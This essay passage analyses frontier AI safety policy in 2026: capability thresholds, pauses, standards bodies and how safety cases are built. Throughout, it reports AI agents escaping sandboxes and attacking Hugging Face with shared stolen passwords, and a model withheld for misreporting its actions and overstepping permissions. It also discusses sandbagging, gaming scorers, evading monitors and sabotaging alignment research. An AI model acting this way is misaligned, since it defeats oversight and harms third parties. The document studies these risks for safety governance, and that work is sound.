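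An AI system doing alignment research could also sabotage it or deliberately do it badly. Containment is a poor solution because keeping a system from causing severe harm doesn't make it try its best. For this reason, Shah and colleagues think only aligned systems can reliably help align their successors. Small risks also add up across generations. If each generation has a 95% chance of aligning the next, and nobody can repair a failure, the chance that ten generations all succeed is about 60%.

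Scher and colleagues consider this plan an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early AI systems may not be able to solve the hard research problems quickly, while more capable systems would bring more of the danger they are supposed to reduce. This objection is strongest if alignment requires deep conceptual advances. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of working, but agrees it could fail for lack of time, money or computing power. He therefore considers restraint on AI development extremely important, though he doubts that governments would sustain a global pause. If he is right, slowing AI development and using AI for safety research are more useful together than either is alone.

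### Preventing harm that comes sooner

Protecting Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been worthwhile even if the same measures were useless against a superintelligence. Similarly, a hospital benefits when its records survive an attack, regardless of what happens ten years later. The hypothetical safeguard discussed earlier had a net benefit of $900 million, all of it from preventing losses caused by existing agents.

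Sienicki and Sienicki support part of this reply. They think that limited systems can already be hard to control and that many deployments of the same model can make the same error. But they don't think this shows that moderately capable systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Anyone who claims they could must describe a credible path to that outcome and explain why people couldn't recover along the way. The case for acting now therefore rests on serious but recoverable harms.

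A supporter of a halt could answer that safeguards do harm if they make people comfortable enough to continue developing AI. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. A safeguard with a net benefit of $900 million would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of catastrophe by even 1 in 110,000. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has measured such an effect, and safeguards could easily have the opposite one. Monitoring uncovers incidents that make people more worried, as OpenAI's reports in 2026 probably did. The danger of false comfort is a good reason not to describe a safeguard for current agents as a solution for superhuman ones, but it doesn't justify leaving a hospital unprotected.

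### A series of small steps or a sudden jump

How useful today's safeguards will be depends greatly on how AI abilities grow. In an invented example, a developer tests every new model in 1,000 sandbox runs.

If ability grows in small steps, the current model escapes in 2% of runs, and each new model would double that rate if nothing else changed. The developer studies about 20 escapes each time and fixes enough flaws to halve the rate, so it stays at 2%. Without the fixes, it would reach 64% after five more models. Approvers and monitors also begin to make mistakes that staff can notice and correct. Today's safeguards are valuable in this case because they provide practice and data, even if the developer eventually replaces them all. A halt would still prevent a final, fatal mistake if one were coming, but it would be harder to justify while the developer could correct each failure.

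If capabilities jump suddenly, the first three models escape the sandbox in 2% of runs and the fourth would escape in 64%. The developer's usual fixes would only halve this to 32%. The model may also have become much better at deceiving people, in which case approval and monitoring would fail along with the sandbox. The most useful remaining measures are those that don't involve the agent, such as offline backups, repaired software and stocks of protective equipment. A halt would have been better, but it would have had to begin while all the results still looked reassuring.

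Small steps can also come too quickly for safeguards to keep up. Barak considers an optimistic case in which AI systems train their own successors, and the time needed for each falls from eight months to four, then two, and so on. All the steps together would take 16 months, which he uses to show that even such rapid improvement wouldn't happen in an instant. But a developer that needs three months to update its safeguards would keep up for only the first year. After that, each new model would arrive before the safeguards for the last one were ready, so gradual improvement would in practice amount to a sudden jump.

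Several observations would help tell these paths apart. Before training a model, a developer could publish a forecast of its scores on a broad set of tests. Small forecast errors over many models would be evidence of small steps, while a large gain across unrelated skills would be evidence of a jump. The developer could also run an old, unmodified monitor on each new agent. There would be time to replace the monitor if its detection rate declined gradually, but not if it collapsed from one model to the next. The developer should also compare the time between models with how long it actually takes to install a fix.

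Failures outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. If they grow slowly in size, that would support Barak's view. If they stop, the systems may have become safer or better at hiding their failures. Researchers could try to tell which by training models to hide a fault and checking whether their tests find it, but a model that learned to deceive on its own might be harder to catch.

Barak says he would move toward Yudkowsky and Soares' view if AI systems began to behave completely strategically, or if someone found a way to get much more intelligence without more computing power. One skeptic in the same discussion would become more hopeful if developers could reduce failures on today's safety tests to nearly zero, or fully explain how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, works. Another commenter warns against using the failure rate as a standard, because researchers may mistake fewer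 visible failures for progress.

None of these observations guarantees that the next step will be small. Shah and colleagues recommend wider safety margins when progress is less predictable. For example, a developer whose forecasts have often been 20 points too low should prepare safeguards for a model that scores at least 20 points above its next forecast.

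## Thresholds, release decisions and pauses

Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say a model will need stronger safeguards. They try to set these thresholds in advance because a decision made in the week before a launch is likely to favor the launch.

### How to set a threshold

To set a threshold, a developer starts with a harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and works out how a model could contribute to it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares how twelve companies do this. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of those paths.

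The developer also has to choose what to compare the model with. OpenAI's lower biological threshold concerns whether a model meaningfully helps a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the previous one, ten models in a row could each add three percentage points to a novice's chance of success, or 30 points in total, and none would look like a significant step.

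Next, the developer needs tests that would reveal the ability. The developer has to try hard to get the model's best performance, because a model that refuses to answer or lacks the right tools will score lower than it would in an attacker's hands. METR found this step in seven of the twelve policies.

Models improve between tests, so the developer also needs a margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 and that scores rise by three points a month. The developer tests every two months, needs three months to build safeguards, and thinks its tests could underestimate the model by five points. It should start building at a score of

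60 − 3 × (2 + 3) − 5 = 40.

If progress doubles to six points a month, the starting point falls to 25, which current models may already have passed.

Finally, the developer specifies which safeguards it will require beyond the threshold, and what it will stop doing until they are in place.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on the most severe dangers, has two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is Critical if it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

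In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It chose that level as a precaution, according to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. It later rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra.

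A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks at every level of severity. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra qualified. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the test material had been in its training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had known about. When experts directed it at a well-protected browser and operating system, it found new flaws in both and developed working attacks.

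This is good evidence of a large advance, but it doesn't establish how many systems count as "many", so the designation involved some judgment. OpenAI chose the cautious reading and tightened security as soon as it couldn't rule out the Critical level. However, only six months passed between its first High model and the warning about Astra, and Clymer and colleagues think most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

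The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a different weakness in the framework. Some of the agents ran on Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, so the strictest rules for development didn't apply to it. Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, but the attack also depended on the agents' inclinations and on weak isolation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach beyond the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework.

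The framework was due for a rewrite anyway, because Astra had reached Critical, the highest level, which left no higher cyber threshold for a more capable successor.

### Who decides whether the safeguards are good enough

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that OpenAI does not define numerically. Twenty-five days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI judged that the model's safeguards met this standard. That judgment may have been right, but the leaders who made it also run a business that needs to sell the model.

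In late September, OpenAI published guidelines under which the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve the training of a frontier model. The blogger thezvi likes having several vetoes but wants the board and the technical staff to have them too, because the three current veto holders are all senior managers.

METR's comparison dates from December 2025, when the three leading companies had fairly similar policies:

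| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical | Capability Thresholds | Critical Capability Levels |
| Main dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI research | The same as Anthropic, plus harmful manipulation and misalignment |
| Lower biological threshold | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon | Help for groups with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm at a severe scale |

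All three policies had conditions for halting both release and development. Of the twelve companies, nine had such conditions for release and eight for development. Of the three policies, only Google DeepMind's had separate thresholds for misalignment. These matter because a model that behaves worse can become more dangerous without becoming more capable.

These policies are mostly voluntary. Twenty companies had promised to publish one, but only twelve had done so by December 2025. Each company also applies its policy to its own models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). That access would help evaluators check Anthropic's decisions but wouldn't let them overrule those decisions.

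### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic once promised to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic made this pledge conditional, with a new policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) attributes the change to a desire to maintain the pace of development.

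There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a company that pauses alone can lose its lead and influence to a less careful rival. A promise that the company expected to break under pressure would also be worth little and could mislead people who relied on it.

Transformer called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic judges its own lead, so in a difficult month it could conclude that the lead was too small to require a pause. If every developer adopted the same condition, two equally advanced companies would both continue, even if both would have been glad to stop together.

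Anthropic slowed some of its work later that year anyway. A company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders can't rely on a pause that depends on what its managers think at the time.

### What each pause covered

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also interrupted reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for its newest models intended for release. The other main interruptions covered different work and lasted for different periods:

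| Interruption in 2026 | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Reinforcement learning for its newest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | One large reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements | Varied; many tasks were still on hold on August 18 |
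| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the measures Anthropic took in August after its models breached three organizations. Suspending an evaluation removes the risk of running it but also delays the information it would have provided. Anthropic later delayed pretraining and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. According to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Proposes Limits on AI Intelligence to Ensure Human Control*, the company wanted the time to strengthen security and alignment.

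OpenAI paused training in September after an agent's contact with an outside chatbot. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own barriers. The agents found previously unknown flaws and faulty settings that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on October 1. It also reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors, though this was its own assessment.

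The work also helped people outside the company, because the agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by many popular web programs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the flaw affected security, but no new version had come out. Brotli's developers released one after OpenAI reported the flaw. The specific repairs that came out of the eleven-day pause are better evidence of its value than its length.

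OpenAI has said that its stricter security came at "great cost and delays" and that the September pause hurt its competitive position, but it gave no figures for either. The two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, which is between an eighth and a fifth of closed models' lead over open ones in cyber ability. A developer's lead over another closed developer can be much smaller, and a pause of that length could eliminate it.

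### The model that OpenAI withheld

In late September, OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't one of the paused models. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra. Jain said it was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and that it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used external tools and services when that might be unsafe.

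The decision shows why developers need more than capability thresholds. Both faults concern the model's inclinations and could have appeared in a model with the same abilities as its predecessor. Only tests of its behavior would have found them, so developers also need such tests and a rule that a new model must not behave worse than the old one.

It is less clear how much this reveals about OpenAI's willingness to sacrifice revenue for safety. Chief executive Sam Altman described it as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. A coding agent that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a risk. OpenAI also hoped to train the underlying model further and use it in later releases, so it didn't lose its whole investment. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted and that endangered only outsiders.

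A model withheld from the public can still be dangerous inside the company, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Axios reported, according to Business Standard, that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are far more capable than public ones, and that employees wonder whether they can reliably monitor these models.

### Why one company hesitates to pause alone

Suppose that two developers each decide whether to pause, and that the value to the first developer, in invented units, depends on what the other does:

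| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 4 | 1 |

The developer and its rival would each get 3 if both paused and 1 if both continued. But the developer gains one unit by continuing, whatever the rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, both continue. A penalty of 2 for continuing would change the bottom row to 2 and −1, and pausing would then be better in both cases.

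Companies may be less greedy, or more frightened, than this. Suppose that a developer fears an accident enough to value continuing alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then want to pause if the rival did. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is better when

3p > 2p + (1 − p),

which means p above one half. No penalty is necessary in this case, but the developer needs good reason to believe that its rival will pause too. Shared standards and outside inspections can provide that.

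The right remedy depends mainly on which version is closer to the truth. OpenAI's public statements fit the second. Its *People must remain in control of the future* complains that the company makes serious safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Anthropic's removal of its unconditional pledge is also consistent with being willing to pause if others did. But every company has an incentive to describe itself this way, and a developer that hasn't joined the discussion may think differently.

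Competitors can also cooperate informally. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its next large models until the end of the year, unless somebody caught up with Claude Opus 5.5. He didn't want an official commitment because agreements between rivals to delay products can raise competition law concerns. He points out that this problem disappears when a law requires the delay.

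### A limit on how smart AI may become

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

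The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next, in a text of N words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is appealing as a common measure because it doesn't depend on a particular set of problems that models eventually solve completely.

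It also has serious weaknesses, some of which Pachocki acknowledges. The figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and they don't capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. According to TechCrunch, the values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also doesn't measure a model's inclinations, such as the persistence of the research model behind most of the July attack. OpenAI does propose using other evaluations alongside perplexity, and it wants the criteria for crossing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

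At the start of December 2026, the industry limits were still a proposal. Pachocki had not said what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Altman and Brockman had not specified who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. The limit set relative to human ability would also do little about current agents, which are far from superhuman. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards at each threshold could help sooner, if developers set the first threshold low enough.

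### A private standards body

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is modeled on the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision, but it would have no government oversight. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

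The AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are pushing to set up would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit independent auditors and work out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. As of September, the planners hadn't decided whether the organization would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the American government's testing center.

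Such a body could give each company the assurance it lacks, because an auditor can tell one developer whether another is meeting the standard. But it would probably not cover Meta or many open-model developers at first, although it might include them once their models reached a certain level. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. If three developers pause and a fourth doesn't, the three are in the same position as a developer that pauses alone.

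Some people in the industry also worry that the founders could use the standards to hold back competitors, especially open-model developers. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organization would solve the problem, since companies and officials sometimes create one mainly to respond to public concern. The body would be easier to trust if outsiders held most of the votes and it publicly named members that failed an audit.

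### Binding rules

Laws can apply even to companies that would not make safety commitments voluntarily. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that ignores its framework can break the law. But each company writes its own framework, so it can avoid a difficult obligation by setting a high threshold or using vague language.

Developers can follow the European Union's code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. A developer whose model reached the top level would therefore have to define a higher one. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how it meets the European and Californian requirements.

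The EU has postponed other parts of its AI law. In July, it moved the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

On November 30, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced systems. OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later, and has also promised to push for international rules on when development should slow or stop. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* notes that such rules would have to cover open models as well as closed ones. On November 23, the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a common framework within a year. That is quick for diplomacy, but Astra went from possibly Critical to designated Critical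 in less than a month.

A court could act faster than a legislature. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards. An order against one developer would leave its rivals free to continue. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

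## How a safety case is built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is supposed to show that a model's safeguards are good enough, which a capability threshold doesn't do. The threshold only marks when a model needs stronger safeguards.

Engineers could write a small safety case for a bridge, with the top claim that it can safely carry trucks of up to 40 tonnes. This follows from two subclaims, that the deck can bear the weight and that the supports can. The evidence is load tests and the steel supplier's certificates. The engineers also assume that only one truck crosses at a time. A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument, such as rust inside the supports where inspectors can't see it. The top claim is deliberately narrow and doesn't cover 60-tonne trucks or earthquakes.

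Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, put the burden of proof on the developer, so readers should treat a system as unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them. The developer has to explain why its test results and good practices show that the system is safe, because a list of them is not a safety case. Someone else then reviews the argument, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision.

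A top claim can be very specific. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, an AI system is too risky if it has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Nobody could confirm this by waiting to see what happens. To be 95% confident that the risk was below that level, people would need

ln(20) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million

years of operation without such an event. The confidence has to come from the argument instead. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, leave the number out and claim only that the risk is not unacceptable, because they think a figure would suggest more rigor than present methods allow. This seems more honest, but it lets a developer decide for itself what is acceptable unless somebody else sets the standard.

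### From nuclear plants to AI companies

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. At the time, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport usually showed that a product was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about how its own system might fail. Safety cases later spread to defense, aviation and self-driving cars. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used one standard type of diagram.

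There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but that critics think they give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write and review. Serious accidents are rare, so it would take a very long time to show that safety cases reduce them. The experience of other industries is a reason to try safety cases for AI, but it doesn't prove that they will work.

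### Unable, prevented or unwilling

A developer can argue in three main ways that an agent won't break into a hospital's network. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the agent couldn't break in even if it tried with all safeguards off. In a safeguards argument, the developer grants that the agent might be able to attack but claims that the sandbox, permissions and monitoring would prevent it. In a trust argument, the developer claims that the agent wouldn't try.

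The inability argument is the simplest, because the developer doesn't have to know anything about the agent's inclinations or the quality of its sandbox. But it stops working once agents become capable enough. Nobody could honestly claim that GPT-6 Astra is unable to attack computer networks, since it has found unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. The argument can also fail in one field before another, so a developer might still defend it for biological weapons, where the evidence is less clear, while needing a different argument for cyberattacks.

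Replacing it takes new kinds of evidence. For a safeguards argument, testers assume that the agent will try to cause harm and measure how often the safeguards stop it. For a trust argument, they have to find out what the agent does when it has a chance to misbehave. An agent that stays inside a very strong sandbox may have had no way out, so its record is poor evidence that it is trustworthy. If a well-behaved agent never tries to leave, its record is also weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

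In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, examine its models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage the models to work covertly against their developer, that demanding tests don't bring out such behavior, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The first three belong to a trust argument. The fourth is about a safeguard, and it matters because the absence of known attempts is much weaker evidence if nobody could have noticed one.

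OpenAI changes its main safety argument as a model moves toward release. It says it can't yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring then. As a model gets wider access, its good behavior and the controls in the surrounding system matter more. OpenAI therefore needs its best evidence about a model's inclinations before it relaxes the sandbox, when the model has had the fewest realistic chances to misbehave.

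### A case for one coding agent

Suppose a developer wants to sell a modest coding agent that maintains websites for shops. The developer wants to show that the agent couldn't carry out a damaging attack on a network. The steps below follow the template by Goemans and colleagues, but the agent and its test results are invented.

The developer first writes a top claim and states its limits. For example, the developer might claim that this version of the agent poses no unacceptable risk of a damaging network attack for the next six months, because it isn't capable of one. The claim would apply only while the agent has its present tools and is sold only through the developer's online service.

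It then divides attacks into familiar kinds and new kinds. The developer can't write tests for attacks nobody has imagined, so for new kinds it relies on a plan to watch for unexpected attacks, revise the safety case if it finds any, and take the agent offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters: the harm could happen before anyone notices, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product that is making money.

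For the familiar kinds, the developer describes scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a "technical non-expert", someone less skilled than an apprentice in computer security, uses AI to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues considered only people who use AI to attack, and in 2024 they called the danger of AI systems acting on their own speculative. After the events of July 2026, the developer also needs a scenario in which nobody intends an attack. For example, an agent that can't finish a website repair might try to break into a supplier's server.

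There are too many scenarios to test them all. The template calls for testing the easiest ones, on the assumption that an agent that fails at an easy attack is unlikely to succeed at a harder one. This assumption is more reliable for people than for AI agents, whose abilities are very uneven. An agent might fail at an easy attack that requires phoning an employee but succeed at a technically harder one that requires only code. The developer should choose scenarios that are easy for the agent being tested, even if a human attacker would find them hard.

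Next, the developer chooses tasks that can stand in for a real attack, with one set about finding flaws and another about exploiting them. In each task, the agent gets a point if it obtains a hidden flag, as in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. To find out what the scores mean, the developer also gives the tasks to people. Technical non-experts with only a search engine solve 10%, while apprentices in computer security solve 40%. The template's question is whether AI could raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level, so the developer sets the limit at 25%, which leaves a margin below the apprentices' 40%.

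Finally, it runs the tests, including one on a simulated company network like AISI's, where an attack takes 32 steps.

| Test and invented result | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone finds 12% of hidden flaws | It is poor at finding flaws like these | Other types of flaw |
| The agent alone exploits 9% of known flaws | It could do little with a flaw that someone else had found | Attacks with stolen passwords, which may not need a flaw |
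| Non-experts with the agent solve 14% of both sets | It doesn't turn a non-expert into an apprentice | Skilled attackers, or people more determined than paid volunteers |
| The agent never gets past step 9 in 20 attempts on the network | It can't connect the steps of a long attack | Much longer attempts, or many agents working together |

The last result is less impressive if the developer counts only completed attacks. If an agent fails all 20 attempts, the developer can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is no higher than about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. At $85 an attempt, AISI's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, this would cost about $25,500, much less than training a model. Where the agent fails also matters. An agent that gets stuck at step 9 every time is much further from success than one that keeps failing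 at step 31, although neither has completed an attack.

### Where the tests can mislead

The weakest part of the argument is the developer's assumption that the agent will be safe in the real world because it scored below 25% on every test.

The agent may have done badly because the developer didn't try hard enough to get its best performance. Suppose engineers give it a browser, better instructions and software that lets it check its own work, and its score for finding flaws rises from 12% to 19%. They then fine-tune it on solved examples, and the score reaches 27%, which is over the limit. If attackers can only type requests into the online service, 19% may be the fair score to use. If customers can fine-tune the agent, or if someone might steal its weights, the developer has to use 27%, and the inability argument fails.

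Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers keep improving the tools, instructions and training until further work brings little improvement and the agent no longer fails for silly reasons. But others may have better secret methods, and a government could train an agent on a private collection of software flaws. This is another reason to set the limit well below the dangerous level.

The tasks may also differ from a real attack. An agent that can take over AISI's undefended network might still fail against a defended one. But failure on an easy test can be strong evidence for an inability argument, because an agent that can't take over an undefended network would almost certainly fail if the same network were defended.

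This reasoning fails when agents have help in practice that they lacked in the test. In July, about 700 agents shared stolen passwords and divided up the work of attacking Hugging Face. Testing them one at a time would have revealed little about what they could do together. OpenAI's tests also missed failures that appeared once its employees used a long-running model. To be representative, a test needs to include as many agents as will be used in practice and give them the same amount of time and access.

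A model that recognizes a test might do badly on purpose, for example to avoid restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues judged that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. That judgment is out of date for today's leading models, though this doesn't mean that they sandbag. The agents in July were aiming for high scores, which is the opposite of sandbagging, but they planned their behavior around how they expected a scorer to check them.

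Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions should also make it hard for the model to keep its score low by deliberately underperforming. The developer can then compare the resulting score with those of earlier models in the same family, and a score far below the trend is suspicious. Neither check is conclusive, because the solutions may be poor examples for that model, which might be able to use a method the testers never considered.

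Tools added after release can invalidate the safety case even if every test was accurate when it was run. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of improvements in instructions and supporting software, and they require a new safety case once a system has improved by more than that. Suppose the coding agent scores 19% now and the developer expects new tools to add eight points a year. The agent would reach 27% after a year but only 23% after six months, which is why the top claim lasts for six months. If a customer connects a tool for scanning networks in the second month, the claim no longer covers that customer. A case for an open-weight model has to last far longer, because the developer can't withdraw the model after six months.

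### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of ability.

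The documents would cover training, containment and monitoring. The training section is the closest to a trust argument. Developers would use agents and people to find faulty tasks that reward cheating. They would also hide the models' written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach models to disguise it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set levels of test recognition that would block further progress.

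According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team must look for holes in the argument and write a dissent that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The team in charge of the training has to answer it. This organized search for defeaters is probably the most useful of the proposals, since the people who planned a run will find it hard to see what they missed. The senior leader of the run is personally responsible for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for immediately pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

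These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model by employees or the public. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a safety case limited to training runs might not have covered it. By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. These measures would close much of the gap if the reviews are as demanding as the training guidelines.

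thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that a developer that really did everything on OpenAI's list would be far ahead of present practice. However, he doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about OpenAI's habit of listing risks one by one. A list can include only the risks that somebody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues consider this perhaps the central difficulty with safety cases for AI, since nobody knows how many scenarios are enough. thezvi would also count any attempt at misbehavior as an incident, even if the safeguards stopped it. This would help both kinds of argument, because a blocked attempt is good news about the sandbox and bad news about the agent.

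### "Low" and "very low" at Anthropic

Anthropic had a similar idea earlier. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a requirement to make "an affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic now publishes its conclusions in risk reports and its models' system cards, where it rates risks in terms such as "very low" and "low".

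Risk ratings given in words are hard to check, though unlike numbers they don't imply more precision than the company has. One reader may take "very low" to mean one chance in 100, while another takes it to mean one in 100,000. For a possible loss of $10 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million for the first reader and $100,000 for the second. If Anthropic moved a risk from "very low" to "low", readers would learn that it had gone up but not whether it had doubled or grown a hundredfold. A rating is only a top claim, so the useful part of such a report is the argument supporting it. Anthropic could make the ratings more informative by giving a rough range for each one and naming the findings that would change it.

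A risk report also has a different purpose from a safety case. It is meant to estimate how large the risk is, whatever the answer, while a safety case is meant to show that a system is safe enough. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, prefers risk reports. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A company can combine the two by estimating the risk first and then deciding whether it is acceptable.

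### The objection from York

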